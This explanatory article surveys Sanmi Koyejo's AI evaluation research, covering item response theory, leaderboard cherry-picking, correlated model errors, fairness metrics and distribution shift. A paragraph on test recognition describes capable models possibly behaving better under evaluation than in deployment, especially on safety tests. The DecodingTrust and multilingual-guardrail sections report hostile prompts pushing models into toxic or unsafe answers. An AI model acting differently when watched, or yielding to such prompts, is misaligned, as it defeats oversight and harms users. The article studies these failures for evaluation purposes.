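The method still needs human judgement. It may flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest, and it misses any question that every model fails, because such a question has no correlation with the others. The results improved with more models and more varied ones. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is hard to achieve for a new or expensive benchmark.

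### Forecasting from fifty questions

Koyejo's group has also returned to predicting how well a larger model will do, a problem his earlier work left open. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's estimated ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. They fit that line on small models, extend it to the larger size, and use each question's difficulty to convert the predicted ability into a score. They use the probability the model gives to the correct option instead of right-or-wrong marks.

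They tested this on 6,612 saved versions of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of text. They used the smaller models to predict which of two mixtures would produce the better billion-parameter model. They calibrated the questions on five mixtures, then used only 50 questions per benchmark for the other 20 mixtures.

The method outperformed the best traditional method, which used every question, on four of the ten benchmarks and matched it on three. On the other three, it found no usable trend, apparently because the questions were too similar in difficulty to distinguish between models. In Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026), Koyejo called the result "a better signal with less work", but that description fits only the four benchmarks where the method did better.

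The reduction is also slightly smaller than the 99.9% stated in the paper's abstract. Fifty questions on each of ten benchmarks is 500 out of 37,682, a cut of 98.7%. Neither figure includes the work of calibration.

In a result that bears directly on early warning, Truong and colleagues estimated ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used it to predict the curve for the harder half, with low error in most cases. But they needed to know how difficult the hard questions were, which they estimated from models that had already answered them. The method therefore works for established benchmarks but can't yet predict when a model will first do something that no model has done.

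### Who runs the test, and who picks the result

Good statistics do not help much if a developer can choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper Koyejo co-authored, describes how some companies test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and publish only the best result.

If a company submits ten equally good versions of a model, the highest score will be, on average, about 1.5 standard errors above their true level. An outsider who sees only that score and its ordinary error bar cannot correct for the other nine versions or reproduce the selection. The remedy is mostly rules, such as requiring companies to disclose every version they test.

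AIMS has made this a research topic. The call for papers for its first workshop, *AI Measurement Science* (2026), held in San Francisco in October, describes evaluation as a game between the learner and the evaluator and invites work on private, randomized and adaptive leaderboards.

### When models agree and are wrong

Koyejo also told Astrobites that AI systems often agree with each other even when they are wrong. He didn't name the study, but it is probably Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues' *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), which he co-authored and which appeared a few months before the interview. They tested whether polling several models, or polling one model repeatedly, makes answers more truthful when they are hard to check. Across five benchmarks, polling did not consistently improve accuracy, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer.

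Polling models works when their errors are independent. If five models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

Other research supports him. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong option, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

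The problem also affects evaluation, since developers often use language models as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same company. In up to 28% of comparisons, two systems differed significantly when each vote was counted as independent evidence, but not after a correction for shared errors.

Agreement is still useful in some settings. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that consensus can help on reasoning problems, and helps more when the models' errors are less correlated. Sometimes the models are also right and the test is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models had failed, and found some cases where the models agreed because the question was flawed.

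### Do human concepts fit machines?

Psychometrics was developed for people, and a test that measures reasoning in a student may measure something else in a machine. Salaudeen, who organised a Stanford workshop on AI measurement with Koyejo and Angelina Wang, told Stanford HAI that AI models quite possibly have "a very different set of behavior-explaining traits than humans". In one workshop exercise, participants walked to different parts of the room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements. They ended up scattered, with almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system or whether AI systems have such a property.

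Truong and colleagues raise a similar doubt in their 2025 paper on amortized evaluation. Because training computation predicts ability so well, they suggest that "ability" may partly measure how closely a model fits the text of the internet, and "difficulty" how much a question differs from that text. If so, the ability score is still useful for prediction, but calling it a measure of reasoning would be a mistake.

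Koyejo and his colleagues concede in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the AIMS textbook, that no purely statistical procedure can show that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Some of the workshop's organisers have started a shared dictionary of AI traits, modelled on one in cognitive science. *Measurement to Meaning* argues, more practically, that if a score reliably predicts success at a task, people can use it for that purpose even while they disagree about which trait lies behind it. This seems right for a hospital choosing a model for a known task, but it is less help to someone who wants to know how a model will behave in an untested situation.

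### Too few models, and too similar

Exam boards calibrate questions on thousands of people, but AI benchmarks often have results from fewer than a hundred models, many of them closely related. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues simulated 18,000 conditions based on six common benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

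Governments have already begun to use item response theory. According to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the US government's testing body CAISI used it in judging that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

*Item Response Scaling Laws*, which predates the criticism, partly answers it. A language model can supply probabilities or answer the same question many times, which gives more information than a student's single right or wrong answer. With this extra information, two test-takers were enough to recover the difficulty of the questions in simulations of the simplest item response model, compared with at least 64 using right-or-wrong marks. But Truong and colleagues drew the simulated abilities from a bell curve and added very little noise, so the result does not address Jiang and colleagues' worry about clustered or lopsided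 groups of models.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Item response theory also assumes that a model's ability stays constant while evaluators measure it. In a research roadmap that Koyejo co-authored, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note that scores shift when developers update models or when test questions leak into the training data. They see the same problem in schools, where an exam changes what students learn.

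A model that can detect when it is being tested creates a worse problem. In late 2026, the system cards that developers publish with new models described signs of this in some of the most capable ones. If such a model behaves better under test than in use, adding questions will only narrow the error bar around the wrong number. The error is likely to be largest on safety tests, where the incentive to behave differently is strongest. In the validity framework, this is a failure of external validity. The remedy would be evidence from real use, which is harder to collect and much harder to standardise. The AIMS workshop's call for papers covers gaming, leaked questions and monitoring deployed systems, so Koyejo's colleagues are working on closely related problems, but none of the methods above solves this one.

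## Which risks does he stress, and how does he approach robustness and fairness?

Koyejo mostly talks about harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, unequal medical care and models that fail in new settings. His approach to robustness and fairness follows from his work on metrics. Someone has to decide which errors matter most and then check whether a model avoids them where people will use it.

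### Harms already under way

When NJIT asked him whether people should be alarmed about the rise of AI, Koyejo replied that AI had been around for a long time and that automated systems were already involved in web searches, fraud detection and hiring. ChatGPT, he said, had mainly made the public more aware of it. He said he was trying to make sure that AI's effect on society was "more beneficial than not".

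In other answers, he says more clearly that he worries AI systems can carry old discrimination forward because they use past behaviour to predict future behaviour. He gave a mild example of video cameras that work differently for people with different skin tones, and a serious one of police software that makes more mistakes on people with darker skin, which can lead to wrongful imprisonment.

He also described his own research on COVID care, which found systematic differences in care and outcomes between demographic groups. Language was a particularly good predictor of these differences, with patients who did not speak English well having worse care and worse outcomes. The interview gives no figures, and a correlation like this can't show how much of the difference in outcomes came from the care. Koyejo said it is sometimes hard to separate biological differences from the biases of decision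 makers. But a model trained on such records to imitate doctors' decisions would probably learn to give the same patients worse care.

Astrobites reported in 2026 that Koyejo does not describe himself as either optimistic or pessimistic about AI. He wants careful evaluation before anyone makes big claims.

Koyejo has said little on record about catastrophic risk. His interviews with NJIT, Astrobites and TIME contain nothing on whether AI could escape human control or cause mass deaths. His remark to Quanta Magazine that the transition to new abilities is "much more predictable than people give it credit for" is about forecasting, not danger. On misuse, TIME wrote that his work aims to make AI less vulnerable to "bad actors", but the phrase is the reporter's. Virtue AI's security business doesn't show how large he thinks the danger is either.

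The best evidence of his views on regulation is a 2025 policy brief he wrote with Salaudeen and two other colleagues. They warn that poor benchmarks could make unsafe systems seem safe or lead to unnecessary restrictions on safe ones. They want developers to state which claims their evaluations support, and why the evidence is valid, before anyone deploys AI in a critical area such as health care. This would regulate the quality of evidence but leaves open how much risk a government should accept.

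### Asking a doctor which mistakes matter

Once Koyejo's group could optimise almost any classification metric, people asked him which one to choose. On The TWIML AI Podcast, he explained his answer, metric elicitation, in which an expert compares pairs of classifiers.

A doctor knows that missing a disease is bad and that treating a healthy person has downsides too, such as side effects, but would struggle to put this into a formula. Choosing between two classifiers is easier. The podcast's notes compare the process to an eye exam, where the patient only has to say which of two lenses is better.

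In his course slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, Koyejo gives the error rates of classifiers A and B below. Suppose each screens 100 ill people and 100 healthy people. Classifier C is an invented third option.

| Classifier | Healthy people wrongly flagged | Ill people missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 5 |

If missing an ill person is w times as bad as flagging a healthy one, A costs 50 + w and B costs 10 + 20w. A is better when

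50 + w < 10 + 20w, or w > 40/19 ≈ 2.1.

A doctor who prefers A to B therefore has a w above 2.1. The doctor might next compare A with C, where A is better only if w is above 5. If the doctor picks C, w must be between 2.1 and 5, and further comparisons can narrow the range.

Koyejo developed the method with Gaurush Hiranandani and other colleagues at Illinois. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) showed that it needs few questions. The only classifiers worth considering are those for which fewer false alarms would mean more missed patients. Along a line of these classifiers from most to least cautious, the doctor's satisfaction rises to a single peak and then falls, so comparisons show in which direction the peak lies. A form of binary search can then keep halving the remaining range, and a tenfold gain in precision takes only three or four more halvings.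 Hiranandani's thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), adds that the method tolerates some noise in the doctor's answers and in the measured error rates.

The threshold of 2.1 depends on having equal numbers of ill and healthy people. If only 5% of patients are ill, there are far more false alarms, and A is better only when w is above 40. The doctor therefore needs to see realistic counts as well as error rates.

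One advantage of learning the doctor's priorities instead of copying the doctor's decisions is that w can stay the same when the patients change. A doctor with a w of 10 should prefer A in the first clinic and B in the second. A program that had only learned to pick A would be wrong in the second clinic. On the podcast, Koyejo drew a similar contrast with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behaviour. In his view, researchers in that field care more about reproducing the behaviour than about getting the goals right.

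### When definitions of fairness collide

Choosing a metric is harder when fairness is involved. In the abstract of his 2021 talk, "The Measurement and Mismeasurement of Trustworthy ML", Koyejo called measuring failures the first step towards trustworthy machines and used fairness as his main example of measurement going wrong.

His course slides illustrate the conflict with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The slides describe it as calibrated for equal accuracy across demographic groups. The news organisation ProPublica nevertheless found that Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. Both can be true, as an invented example shows:

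| | Group X | Group Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

By the first two percentages, the tool is equally reliable for both groups, but an innocent member of group X is four times as likely to be flagged. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can make all three percentages the same for both groups. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but somebody still has to decide which inequality is worse. The reoffending figures may also reflect how the police treat each group, and none of the three percentages corrects for that.

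Enforcing a fairness metric can also make outcomes worse. Demographic parity requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, and an otherwise perfect test is limited to flagging 10% of each. It misses half the patients in the first group and none in the second.

Koyejo therefore thinks the choice should depend on the context. In cancer diagnosis, a missed case can kill someone, while a false alarm about reoffending can keep someone in prison too long. In *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020), Hiranandani, Harikrishna Narasimhan and Koyejo extended their method to learn three things from an expert: which errors matter, which gaps between groups matter, and how much accuracy to give up to reduce those gaps. In simplified form, the total cost is

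(1 − λ) × cost of errors + λ × cost of gaps between groups,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one classifier has an error cost of 10 and a gap cost of 8, and another has costs of 12 and 2. An expert who prefers the second has a λ above 0.25. As with w, more comparisons narrow the range.

### Whose preferences count?

One objection is that experts disagree, and that decisions about prison or medical care are political and shouldn't belong to experts alone. A judge, a defendant and a crime victim may all give different answers, and each may be consistent. Allowing for noise in their answers doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it assumes a single true preference behind the noise.

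Koyejo's work allows for consulting more than one person. An abstract for his talk at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute mentions "an expert or an expert panel", and his slides cite later work on groups of stakeholders. But somebody still has to choose the panel and decide how to combine its answers. Even averaging them is a political choice, because it weights all panel members equally and leaves out everyone else.

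Elicitation is more useful for finding out whether a disagreement matters. If one doctor has a w of 3 and another has a w of 30, both prefer A to B but they disagree about A and C, so that is the choice they need to discuss. The method can also show that a hospital's existing metric implies a value of w that nobody there would defend, but it can't determine whose value the hospital should use.

### When the patients change

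Koyejo's 2024 keynotes at CHIL and ECCV were both about distribution shift. He titled the ECCV talk *Is distribution shift still an AI problem?*, but the conference's page has no abstract to show how he answered.

A tool his group built shows why the problem matters in medicine. It looks for signs of disease in X-ray images before the patient has symptoms, starting with diabetes. Suppose such a tool catches 90% of people with diabetes and wrongly flags 10% of those without it (these numbers are invented). In a specialist clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, it flags 270 of them and 70 others, so 79% of its flags are correct. If a hospital uses it on the general public, where 50 in 1,000 have undiagnosed diabetes, it flags 45 of them and 95 others, so only 32% of its flags are correct, although the tool hasn't changed.

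This is label shift, in which the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. An MIT lecture on machine learning for health care distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but those with the same measurements still face the same risk. According to the lecture, this last assumption usually fails. For example, a new treatment can change outcomes for patients whose X-rays look exactly like those in the training data.

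Label shift is fairly easy to correct if the hospital knows the new disease rate. The other changes are harder to detect because the hospital may need to wait for outcomes to notice a problem. This makes testing after deployment important, and Koyejo made a similar point to TIME about the gap between a model's benchmark score and its performance in daily use.

### DecodingTrust

Koyejo's largest study of trustworthiness, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with its successor GPT-4. It is now mostly of historical interest. Koyejo was one of 19 authors, along with Li and Song, with whom he later co-founded Virtue AI. He discussed the study on The TWIML AI Podcast in 2024.

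The study covered eight dimensions:

| Dimension | Standard tests | Harder or hostile tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Both models far less toxic than GPT-3 | GPT-4 more toxic than GPT-3.5 |
| Stereotype bias | Neither strongly biased on most topics | GPT-4 agreed with stereotypes more often |
| Robustness to altered text | GPT-4 better | Both still vulnerable |
| Robustness to unfamiliar text | GPT-4 better with unusual styles | GPT-4 more often admitted not knowing about recent events |
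| Robustness to misleading examples | Neither fooled by counterfactual examples | GPT-4 more vulnerable to deliberately planted ones |
| Privacy | GPT-4 generally better at protecting personal details | GPT-4 leaked more under some wordings |
| Machine ethics | GPT-4 better at recognising moral judgements | GPT-4 easier to mislead |
| Fairness | GPT-4 more accurate on balanced data | GPT-4 less fair on unbalanced data |

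The toxicity results show the contrast most clearly. Wang and colleagues had each model continue each prompt 25 times and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. With harmless prompts and ordinary instructions, the share was 31% for the largest GPT-3 model, 1.2% for GPT-3.5 and 0.3% for GPT-4. With hostile instructions, it was 99% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4.

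Those last two figures are less dramatic than they look, because a 17% chance of toxicity in each continuation already gives a 99% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25. The metric shows that the safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure how badly or distinguish the two models. The average toxicity score of the worst continuation is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rose from 0.13 to 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.11 to 0.91 for GPT-4.

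Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was easier to mislead because it followed instructions more precisely, including harmful ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. If they are right, making a model better at following instructions can improve its scores on ordinary safety tests while making it easier to misuse.

The results apply to two versions of the models from March 2023, so they are weak evidence about current systems. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, counts DecodingTrust among the first broad evaluations of commercial models. The review also notes that such benchmarks measure trustworthiness at only one point in time.

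### Fairness in conversation

Koyejo's group has since become more sceptical of fairness benchmarks. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same fairness questions in 22 formats. The formats differed only in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers, and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons.

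For a typical model and topic, the format explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the metric. These figures are high partly because the only other source of variation was randomness between repeated runs. With 22 formats and five runs of each, format would appear to explain about 19% by chance alone. The rankings are stronger evidence. On some topics, models routinely moved between the top and the bottom when only the format changed, so a company could look fair or unfair depending on how the tester numbered the options.

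As an alternative, Tang and colleagues had two copies of the same model discuss a question. They gave one copy an identity, such as a Black physician, and the other none. When the two disagreed, the researchers recorded how often each copy adopted the other's position, and then changed only the identity. If the model treats people alike, those rates should stay the same.

Across 8 million conversations with eight open models, some models held their positions more firmly when playing a Black, older or female person than when playing a white, young or male one. Six such differences were significant on all three benchmarks, mainly in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models. In the reverse test, GLM 4.7 Flash gave way more often when told that the other speaker was Black rather than white.

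These patterns recur across benchmarks, so they are unlikely to be chance. It is less clear that they measure unfairness to users. How stubbornly a model acts when playing a Black physician may reveal a stereotype, but it doesn't show how the model would treat a Black patient. Tang and colleagues also used one question format for all the conversations. If the format affects two identities equally, that effect cancels out when they are compared, but another format might make the difference between them larger or smaller.

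They define fairness as treating people alike when identity is irrelevant, so someone still has to decide when it is relevant. Koyejo helped create one of their three benchmarks, which tests whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently.

### Safety outside English

Language predicted unequal care in Koyejo's COVID research, and it is also the subject of a paper on chatbot safety. Earlier studies had found that models are more likely to comply with dangerous requests in languages with little training data, such as Swahili. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 315 requests in ten languages. They collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models, many of them the same model with different randomness settings.

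A raw failure rate can't show whether the model, the language or a particular translation is to blame. Zhang and colleagues therefore extended item response theory, treating safety as the model's ability. In simplified form, a safe answer becomes more likely as this quantity rises:

model's safety in that language − (difficulty of the request + difficulty of the language + extra difficulty of that request in that language).

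The last term picks out requests that are unexpectedly hard to handle safely in one language.

GPT models often followed the usual pattern, failing most in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which together gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Grok rarely seemed to misunderstand the other languages, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were also least safe in English. Because many configurations share a model, there are far fewer than 22 independent cases.

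Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the last term, but a few bad translations had large effects. One turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it. Native speakers also looked at 30 well-translated requests with unusually large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. That is too few to establish culture as a general cause, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know why some models are less safe in English.

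The method predicted results well for a language it had not seen, with an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For an unfamiliar family of models, its AUC was 0.834, below the 0.863 of a much simpler method that looked up how often other models had answered the same request safely in the same language. This evidence suggests that a regulator assessing a new company's model would do better with the simpler method.
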